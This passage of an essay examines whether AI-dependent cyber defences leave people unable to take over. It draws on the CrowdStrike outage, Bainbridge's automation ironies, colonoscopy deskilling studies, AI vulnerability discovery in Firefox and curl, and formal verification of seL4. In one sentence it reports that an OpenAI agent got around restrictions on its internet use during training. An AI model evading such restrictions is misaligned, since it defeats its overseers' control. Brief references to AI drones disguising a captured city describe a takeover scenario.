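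CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By its own count, more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, within the normal week-to-week variation. But a business could still be disrupted after its sensors were back online. InformationWeek's *CrowdStrike Aftermath* found Delta Air Lines still struggling about five days after the crash, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Delta put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike denies gross negligence and says that Delta's own decisions about its computers played a part.

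The recovery is evidence against the strongest form of the premise, that people are helpless once automated protection fails. But the conditions for recovery were about as favorable as they could be. Every affected machine showed a blue error screen, so the failures were obvious. The cause was known within hours, and the repair took a few steps. No enemy had planned the failure, although criminals soon exploited it with a fake recovery manual and a fake Falcon update that carried malware.

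Technicians responded to the CrowdStrike outage by removing a bad file so that the Falcon sensor could run again. Nobody took over its task of detecting intruders. A better test of the premise would be a week in which the sensors stayed off, perhaps because an AI provider had cut off access, and a company's own staff had to look for intruders across thousands of machines. The outage doesn't show whether they could have done that.

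### Bainbridge's ironies

There is an old reason to think they would have found it hard. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered industrial plants in which a computer handles normal operation and a person steps in when something goes wrong. By an irony she meant an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they understand, so the people they consider unreliable are left with the tasks the designers found too difficult.

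These tasks need skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge argues that an operator who has spent years watching a computer do this may have become a beginner again. The operator will also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual, without a feel for what it has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

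Watching the computer is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check those decisions as they happen, which is why Bainbridge says that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

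She also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Falcon failed obviously, but the drones in Christiano's story made a captured city look safe. An AI defense that quietly starts to miss one kind of attack would be much harder to recover from than a blue screen, because nobody would know to take over.

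She also worried about the next generation of operators. The supervisors of the first automated plants used to run them by hand, and she thought the plants depended on skills that later operators couldn't be expected to have. If the same is true of computer security, a successful drill today would be little evidence of how analysts would perform in 2040, because those who pass it now learned their trade before AI did much of the work.

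Bainbridge based her argument on other people's research and didn't say how much skill people lose or how quickly. Medical researchers have recently begun to measure this.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Doctors are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

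Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 expert doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers introduced AI in late 2021 for a larger trial, which switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from slight to severe.

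The later patients were somewhat younger and included more men, but the association remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other explanations are harder to exclude. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation, other changes in the mix of patients and trends unrelated to AI. Doctors still found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate as before, though there were too few to rule out a change.

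A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

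| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group was significantly worse without it afterward. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers tested them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and end some time after doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill, since they gained nothing from it. One researcher, Yuichi Mori, worked on both studies.

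The trial was also too small to settle the matter. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and a modest loss of skill could have gone unnoticed. The polyp sizes were the doctors' own estimates, which vary considerably.

Two other studies are mildly reassuring. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' performance without AI did not decline, and an editorial about it was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but the study compared only six doctors.

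Scientific American is gloomier about the early research. It describes the results as "not good" in its headline and reports that reliance on AI degrades the abilities of software engineers as well as physicians. That now looks too confident, at least for colonoscopy. The same article cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. Such surveys measure doctors' fears, which may turn out to be wrong.

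Whether lost skill comes back matters for d/acc. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, a hospital that permanently loses its AI might expect its doctors to regain their skill. But a city whose defenses fail during an attack needs people who can take over that day, so its position is closer to that of the Polish doctors when the AI happened to be off.

None of these studies covered security analysts, so extrapolating from them could overstate or understate how much skill analysts would lose. The colonoscopists always held the instrument and searched for themselves while the AI searched too. An analyst who only approves what an AI has already done gets much less practice and might lose more skill. But much of an analyst's knowledge is about how networks and attacks work, and it may last longer than a colonoscopist's visual skill.

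### Keeping skills on purpose

Organizations can keep skills from disappearing. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to find their position from the sun and stars once satellite navigation seemed to make this unnecessary. It later brought the lessons back because an enemy could jam the satellites' signals or attack the satellites. If satellite navigation fails, an officer with a sextant, an accurate clock and a set of tables can still navigate, though less precisely.

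The example is encouraging, but navigation has advantages that many defenses lack. A ship moves slowly enough that an officer has time to work out its position, and a rough answer is still useful. The stars also move predictably, whereas attackers change their methods, perhaps using AI, so a security analyst's manual skills would need constant updating.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator. She admitted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover every fault either, and she thought it made little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of 'human factors'*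 (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her criticism to training and procedures themselves, which engineers often use as remedies but which can make a problem worse.

Having doctors work without AI to maintain their skills may mean that they miss some disease, and in medicine one can estimate how much. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital performed 100 of its 1,000 yearly colonoscopies without AI, then on that estimate doctors would find no adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with AI. Some studies of everyday practice have found no benefit from AI. If those studies are right, working without it would not harm patients, but the hospital would also have little reason to use it.

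The Polish study also leaves it unclear how much practice would be enough. Of the 1,382 examinations counted after AI arrived, the doctors did 648, or 47%, without it. That is far more practice than any security company is likely to give its analysts, yet the doctors' detection rate still fell. Perhaps they kept their skill but searched less carefully after getting used to help. If so, the answer would be to change how they work with the AI, for example by having them commit to a judgment before they see its markings, though nobody has shown that this would be enough.

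Training of this kind is easy to cut because it means some patients miss out, while the benefit comes only if the AI fails, which may never happen. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest spending on training. A company that pays for this training will look less efficient than a rival that doesn't, until both need it. Companies probably won't preserve these skills voluntarily, so regulators or insurers would have to require drills, as aviation authorities do for pilots.

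### Defenses that act faster than people

If an automated attack can spread through a network in seconds, a person who has to approve each countermeasure will be too late, however much practice and skill she has. An organization that insists on her approval has in effect chosen not to respond. This may be the best argument for letting AI defend networks without human approval.

Bainbridge considered the same problem in nuclear reactors. She thought an operator could shut down a process that can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If the process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever that costs. If engineers can't make the automatic response reliable, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

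An automatic response can work without AI. A reactor's emergency shutdown does one simple thing under conditions that engineers set in advance and can test. A hospital could install a switch that disconnects its network when certain warning signs appear, and staff could work on paper while they investigated. People would still make the important decisions, by choosing the conditions before an attack and deciding afterward whether to reconnect. This works only where stopping is safe. Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that nobody can simply shut down, and shutting down an electrical grid in winter would be nearly as dangerous. An attacker who knows the conditions could also trigger the switch deliberately to close the hospital.

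Another option is to slow things down so that people have time to act. CrowdStrike's engineers withdrew the bad pattern in only 78 minutes, but the company had already sent it to every customer at once. Afterward, the company began releasing patterns to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, pausing each time to check for problems. It also let customers choose when to receive them. A staged release like this would probably have limited the crashes to a small fraction of the 8.5 million computers.

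But a slower release also leaves most customers without the newest protection for longer. CrowdStrike built its fast channel to keep up with attackers, and if attackers use AI to exploit new weaknesses within minutes, every pause for human inspection will become riskier. Reactor designers could follow Bainbridge's advice and decide not to build a reactor, but a hospital can't stop someone else from building a faster attack.

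## AI that finds and patches software flaws

Even a very fast attack usually depends on a bug, or mistake, in somebody's program. If developers fix the bug first, the attack no longer works, and a hospital, for example, doesn't have to react to it within seconds. A bug that an attacker could exploit is called a vulnerability. In 2026 AI models found many thousands of vulnerabilities in web browsers, operating systems and the free software that companies build their products on, but developers have fixed far fewer.

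AI that patches software is used at build time, and the repaired program contains no AI. But developers keep changing their programs, and every change can introduce new flaws. How much people come to rely on the AI therefore depends largely on whether flaws ever become scarce.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

For years the main automated method for finding software flaws was fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and waits for a crash. Fuzzing reaches some parts of a program better than others. The best human researchers found what it missed by reading the code and reasoning about it, which is slow and takes rare skill. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports that computers couldn't do this at all a few months earlier. In Mozilla's judgment, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic,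 now does it as well as the best people.

Someone has to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Mozilla's engineers had tried older models, including GPT-4, but got too many false alarms to use them widely. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes Mozilla's newer system, which writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw and discards those it can't reproduce. This partly answers the objection that defensive accelerationism deepens dependence on AI, because a test that crashes the browser is evidence engineers can check without trusting the model that wrote it. Testing doesn't help with flaws the model overlooks, because the system never writes tests for them.

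Once a flaw is found, models can draft a patch, the code change that removes it, with mixed results. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that billions of devices use. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that some of the AI's patches were almost exactly right but that most repairs still took human work. In one case the model had the problem backward, and its patch would have created the vulnerability the model had reported.

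Developers run the patched program to check that the flaw is gone and that nothing else has broken. A maintainer, the person responsible for a piece of shared software, reviews the change and releases a new version.

Users still have to install the patch. Firefox can update itself, but elsewhere installation may be the hardest step. *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a meeting with a huge American power infrastructure company, whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's code on a Windows computer. The staff asked Stenberg to update it, but he couldn't, because another application had put the file there and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows applications use the same code.

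The delay matters more than it used to, because attackers can learn from a published patch where the old version was weak. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has found signs that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, can work out from a Firefox patch how to attack browsers that don't have it yet. Mozilla has shortened its release cycle since September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026).

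By late 2026, AI does much of the searching and checking and some of the repair. People still decide how serious a flaw is, approve the repair, release the new version and, on many machines, install it.

### DARPA's competition

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The seven finalist teams built systems to find and patch software flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what there was to find.

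DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. A patch took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The final's totals combine the work of seven systems, so a buyer of any one of them would probably find and patch fewer flaws.

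The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in programs written in Java and six in programs written in C, an older language that much of the internet's basic software uses. The teams produced 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java. They had done about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Six real flaws are too few to show that the systems can't repair C, but the lack of C patches is a reason not to assume that success with planted flaws carries over to real ones.

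DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but this understates the cost of a patch because other results also counted as tasks. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a team could also succeed by demonstrating a flaw, assessing a report of one, or submitting several of these results together. The whole final cost about $359,000 in computing, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing that total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each, which overstates the cost because seven teams were searching the same programs. Even the higher figure is small compared with the largest rewards companies pay for reporting a single vulnerability, which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

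DARPA then paid the finalists to try their systems on important open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. To be paid, they had to deal with the programs' maintainers, who had taken no part in the competition and had other work to do.

### The findings of 2026

A single model soon far exceeded these numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity after a month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't yet check most of these claims, because the partners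 keep the details secret until users have had time to update.

Mozilla's results are easier to examine because it has released the fixes. Firefox 148 fixed 22 flaws that an earlier Anthropic model had found, and Firefox 150, in April, fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in total that month, compared with about two dozen in a typical month before.

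OpenAI's models have since been used to find flaws as well. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed 167 security flaws that OpenAI's tools helped identify. In November OpenAI said that another model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 more flaws in Firefox and suggested repairs, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also discovered a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large part of the web. Higgins uses that case in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* to ask who is supposed to make all the repairs.

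Anthropic's scans of open-source software show why he asks. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its Claude models have found there and what happened to them. The count on 2 November was as follows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
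| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review, so the rows are not a simple sequence. The firms confirmed 94% of the reviewed findings, but these include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers will probably never fix because they don't matter in practice. "Patched" means only that a repair exists, and users may not have installed it.

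The security company VulnCheck is much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. VulnCheck calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes between early September and early November. The gap between 217 and 629 is large, but even 629 is a small part of what Anthropic reported.

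Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. It cites more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's findings wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of the company's own findings. If that is right, the duplicates show instead that the count of findings was too high. VulnCheck also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger isn't materializing. But we would also expect few attacks if developers were repairing flaws before attackers learned of them.

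### Whether maintainers kept up

In open-source software, patches mostly haven't kept up with reported flaws so far. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Timing explains part of the shortfall, because developers conventionally get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Anthropic added more than 4,600 entries to its ledger between September and November, so many of the reports were probably still recent.

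The curl project's experience shows what this work is like for maintainers. In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and leaves the maintainers to check the results. The curl team signed up, and on 5 November an automatic email reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg and his colleagues worked through them over several days. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the remaining one was the report that had the problem backward. When Stenberg wrote about it, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

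He says the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. They were also too long, and many described faults that no user had ever encountered. He is glad to know about the bugs, but says the team may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Checking a report takes an expert's time even when the report turns out not to matter.

The same team had already refused all vulnerability reports during July. Stenberg says the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to parts of the program they had neglected because reports had taken up all their attention. No emergency occurred, and no worried company bought a support contract. He doesn't yet know whether attackers gained anything from the pause but would be surprised if they had.

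Organizations with paid staff do better at patching. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in time for a single release. Companies that scanned their own code with Anthropic's Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own programs, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private reporting.

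Some companies now pay for work on shared software too. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat run Lightwell, which rewrites each repair to fit the older versions that their customers still use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports an investment of $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. The companies say they have fixed more than 400 flaws in Java software, though Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that they haven't said which programs were affected or how serious the flaws were. People outside the program have to wait until a repair is released publicly. Seven technology companies gave the volunteers a much smaller sum, $12.5 million in grants, in March 2026, according to the Atlantic Council.

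The objection to d/acc predicts that people will supervise their defenses less and less because supervision slows them down. Something like this has already begun with software flaws. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report, and it has now sent more reports without outside review than with it. Maintainers who can't keep up will be tempted to let AI judge the reports and approve the patches. So far they have mostly resisted. The curl team still reads everything, but a month-long break from reports is not a permanent solution.

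### Buterin's reply and a worked example

Buterin replies that developers can scan a program with the same tools before they release it, while outsiders have no copy to attack. If the scan is good enough, attackers who run their own AI on the released program will find few flaws. The 2026 surge in discovered flaws would then be a one-time effect of clearing out decades of old mistakes.

Mozilla makes a similar case in *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the developer has had a chance to repair it). Until now attackers have had the advantage, because a defender must find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one and, if well funded, could spend months of expert labor looking for it. If AI makes each flaw much easier to find, defenders can search everything, and attackers gain much less from a long search. Mozilla's engineers had seen no flaw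 that an excellent human researcher couldn't have found, and they conclude that "the defects are finite".

Suppose a hypothetical program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities and its developers accidentally add 200 a year. Once a year, a scanner finds 80% of the vulnerabilities present, and the developers repair all the ones it finds. At the end of the first year, the program has 1,200 vulnerabilities, and the developers repair 960, leaving 240. The next year, 200 new ones bring the total to 440, and repairs reduce it to 88. The number left after each year's repairs settles toward 50, because 200 new vulnerabilities bring 50 up to 250, and the developers then repair 80% of those, or 200.

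In general, if developers add *n* flaws a year and the scanner removes a share *r* of those present, the number left after each scan settles at

*n*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With 200 new flaws and a share of 0.8, that is 200 × 0.2/0.8 = 50. The original 1,000 flaws do not appear in the formula, so a badly written old program and a clean new one end up with the same number of flaws if their developers keep making mistakes at the same rate.

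This supports Buterin's case, since the program ends up with a twentieth of the flaws it started with. If the developers scan before each release, users are exposed only to the 50 flaws that remain after the scan, not the 250 present before it. But if scanning stops, the number rises by 200 a year and passes 1,000 again in the fifth year. The repairs already made are permanent and need no AI, but the number of flaws stays low only while scanning continues. In a program that nobody changes, however, the number would fall from 1,000 to 200, then 40, then 8, and would stay at 8 even if the scanner were no longer available.

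This result depends heavily on the assumption that a flaw missed one year has the same 80% chance of discovery the next. A scanner might instead be unable to detect a fixed fifth of all flaws, whatever their age. It would again leave 240 flaws after the first year, but then 280 after the second and 320 after the third, rising by 40 every year until somebody built a better scanner. An attacker with a better scanner would find the flaws that this one missed.

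Or suppose the scanner finds every flaw, but the maintainers have time to repair only 150 a year. The number of unrepaired flaws still grows by 50 a year. Open-source software in 2026 looks more like this case than the first, and the remedy would be more people or trustworthy automatic repair.

Patches can also introduce flaws. If one repair in ten adds a new vulnerability, the original example settles at about 78 instead of 50, which is worse but not disastrous.

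### Evidence that flaws run out

Stenberg (2026) proposes using the age of newly found flaws to test whether AI tools have found nearly everything in old code. If they had, new reports would concern mistakes from the last few weeks, and the average age would fall toward zero. A falling number of discoveries would be weaker evidence, since it could mean that people had stopped looking.

The curl project records how long each vulnerability had been in the code before anyone reported it. In April 2026 neither the average nor the median age had begun to fall, and the team was fixing bugs as fast as ever. "We are not close", Stenberg concluded, though he warned that one project is a very weak basis for statistics. The figures are also early, from only weeks after Glasswing launched.

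Later reports from curl give mixed evidence on whether serious flaws are becoming rare. The 45 claims from OSS Scanner in November contained nothing serious, which might mean that the worst flaws are becoming rare in a program that many people have already searched. But the team has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it now treats some findings that it would once have accepted as ordinary bugs. A month earlier, curl had released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including the first since 2023 that the team rated as high severity, and it brought the release forward because of that flaw. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

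Firefox's record is no clearer. The 167 fixes in one October release are fewer than April's 423, but Mozilla now releases versions more often and gives each internally discovered memory flaw its own public identifier, instead of grouping many under one. Braun and Kerschbaumer, who write its security newsletter, say such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

Perhaps more tellingly, a different model still found 81 flaws in November, after months of work with Mythos Preview and other AI tools. Either Firefox's developers had added many new flaws since the spring or the earlier searches had missed them. The first explanation would fit the version of the example in which the number settles at a low level. The second would fit the scanner with a blind spot, and it would mean that every new generation of models will find many more flaws. Mozilla could help settle the question by publishing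 the ages of these flaws, as curl does.

Developers can also introduce fewer flaws in the first place. Some programming languages, such as Rust, rule out common errors in handling memory. Stenberg estimates that Rust would probably have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities, or 17%. Mathematical proofs can rule out more kinds of error than a language can, and would end the need to keep searching for flaws in the parts of a program they cover.

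AI may increase the number of new flaws as well as reduce it. It helps programmers write much more code, and Mozilla warns in a footnote that the code could become too complicated for people to understand. Mozilla is confident that flaws are finite because Firefox is built from parts that people can reason about one at a time. If developers abandoned that design, the difficulty of finding flaws might grow as quickly as the tools improved, and the people approving the repairs would be in the position of Christiano's factory inspectors.

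### Access to the strongest models

A model that helps developers find software flaws can also help criminals find them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and built 948 working attacks. Companies have responded by giving defenders powerful tools before other people get them, or by giving defenders a stronger version, an approach policy researchers call differential access.

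Anthropic chose which partners could use its model through Project Glasswing, arguing that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. It charged them $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads and $125 per million it writes. In August it found a way for more customers to benefit from a later model, Mythos 5. They can have it scan their code and receive the results, but can't give it instructions directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security.

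The main argument for differential access is that it gives defenders time. That time only helps if they use it to fix flaws, and most of the flaws reported in open-source software remain unfixed. The time is also limited, since Anthropic itself expected other companies to have similar models soon, and the signs Mozilla saw in GLM 5.3 suggest that attackers can already do useful work with a model that nobody can take away from them.

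The arrangement also poses a problem for supporters of d/acc, because it strengthens defense but lets a company decide who counts as a defender. A large bank can become a partner, while a volunteer who maintains a program the bank relies on may have to wait for someone to scan it for her. Customers who receive only results are even more dependent, because they can't ask the model to recheck a part of the program that worries them. Wider release would let more people use the model to defend software, but also to attack it. Buterin's two aims, favoring defense and avoiding concentrated power, therefore conflict more directly here than they do with air filters.

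OpenAI also restricts its models. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to widen access and relax these limits through a program called Daybreak. Software maintainers outside such a program may be refused help, just as attackers would be.

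Access can change suddenly even without a dispute between a company and its customers. Later that month, after one of its agents had got around restrictions on its internet use during training, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Taken literally, that would cover scanning code, since a scanner has to run tests, but the Associated Press described it as a pause in training, so it is unclear whether defenders lost any access. Firefox 159 came out about a month later with fixes for flaws that OpenAI's tools had helped to find, but Mozilla's engineers may have found those flaws before the pause.

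A short interruption would probably do little harm. In the invented example, two months without scanning would leave about 33 more flaws in the program, but the earlier repairs would remain. The danger is greater when developers have a large backlog of flaws, or when attackers keep their tools while defenders lose theirs.

Mozilla could also have turned to another supplier, since it used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI within a year. Anthropic says that generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. These options reduce dependence on any one provider, but not on AI. Human researchers could take over some of the searching if enough of them keep the skill, but they never searched at anything like this scale.

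The systems built for DARPA's competition could serve as a fallback. DARPA required the teams to release them as open-source software, so anyone can study, run and repair them. They still need a language model, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied credits for their models during the competition. Defenders could adapt the systems to an open-weight model and run everything on their own computers, though they would probably find fewer flaws. If this fallback caught half of the flaws each year instead of 80%, the number in the example would settle at 200 instead of 50, which is still far better than growing by 200 every year.

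## Software proved correct by people

Developers who search a program for flaws, with or without AI, can never be sure how many they have missed. For some programs, they can prove mathematically that whole classes of flaw are absent. People used this method, called formal verification, on important software long before language models could help. The finished programs run without AI, so they are a good test of the claim that strong defenses will need AI to operate them.

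### Proving that a balance never falls below zero

Suppose a bank wants to be certain that no withdrawal can leave an account with less than nothing in it. Its program works like this:

```
withdraw(amount):
    if amount <= balance:
        balance = balance - amount
        pay out amount
    else:
        refuse
```

The bank also needs a specification, a precise statement of how the function must behave. For example, if the balance is at least zero before the function runs (the precondition), it must be at least zero afterward (the postcondition).

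Testing can't establish this. If the balance and the amount are both 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 quintillion combinations. A computer that tried a billion per second would need almost 600 years to test them all, while a proof takes four steps.

1. Either the amount is no more than the balance, or it is more. There is no other possibility.
2. If it is no more, the new balance is the old balance minus the amount. Subtracting the amount from both sides of "amount ≤ balance" gives "0 ≤ balance − amount", so the new balance is at least zero.
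3. If it is more, the function refuses and the balance stays the same. By the precondition, it was already at least zero.
4. The balance is therefore at least zero in every case.

A proof checker is a small program that tests each of these steps against a fixed list of rules. Step 2 relies on one rule for what an instruction like "balance = balance - amount" does and another that allows subtracting the same number from both sides of an inequality. The checker also confirms that the proof covers both branches of the program. If a programmer had mistakenly let customers withdraw $10 more than their balance, step 2 would show only that the new balance is at least −10, and the checker would reject the proof.

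Finding a proof can take years of skilled work, but a program can check it mechanically. The program applies the same rules to every proof, even one from someone trying to cheat, so users don't have to trust the person who wrote it.

Once the checker has accepted the proof, nobody has to exercise judgment while the program runs. The bank's computer compares two numbers and subtracts one from the other. It doesn't need a copy of the proof, which covers every balance and every amount, including any that an attacker might choose. The bank needs a new proof only when somebody changes the program, its specification or the machine that runs it.

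The proof may still guarantee less than the bank thinks. If a customer "withdraws" −$50, the program subtracts −50 and the balance goes up by $50. The balance never falls below zero, so the program meets its specification even though it gives money away. A program that emptied every account would also meet it. A better specification would require the amount to be positive, a successful withdrawal to reduce the balance by exactly what the customer receives, and a refused withdrawal to leave the balance unchanged. The checker can't detect that the original specification was too weak, because it compares the program only with what the bank wrote down.

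The proof also uses ordinary arithmetic, which computers don't always follow. Suppose the programmer had written the test as "balance - amount >= 0", which looks equivalent, and stored both numbers in a 32-bit format that can't represent negative numbers. With a balance of 50 and a withdrawal of 80, the subtraction would wrap around to 4,294,967,266 instead of giving −30. The program would pay out the money and leave the customer with a balance of more than four billion.

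Or suppose two cash machines handle the same account at the same moment. Both read a balance of 100, both approve a withdrawal of 80, and both subtract it, which leaves −60. The proof relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else changes the balance between the test and the subtraction.

Computer scientists use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee what it appears to guarantee. It includes the specification, the checker, the hardware and any code the proof doesn't cover. Verification lets people trust this base instead of a large program, which is an improvement if the base is smaller and easier to examine.

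### The seL4 kernel

In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, mainly at the Australian research center NICTA, describe what they believe was the first proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. A single mistake in a kernel can undermine everything else on the computer, so designers who care about security try to keep kernels small. seL4 is a microkernel, so even device drivers run outside it. A mistake like CrowdStrike's in a program outside the kernel might crash that program but shouldn't bring down the kernel.

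The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, which is closer to the processor's own instructions. The team compared the C code with two more abstract descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one defines what each operation does but leaves some choices open. For example, it lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any program that is ready. The more detailed description specifies how to choose, by working through queues in order of priority. The team proved that the C code does only what the detailed description allows, and that the detailed description allows only what the abstract one allows, so the C code always conforms to the abstract description.

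The proof implies that, as long as its assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no program can subvert it by sending it a malformed request. The proof does not restrict what programs do, so it covers malicious programs as well as badly written ones. It also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, if they work by sending requests to the kernel.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, reports that its 200,000-line proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code but not the assembly code or the code that starts the kernel. The team also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, were correct.

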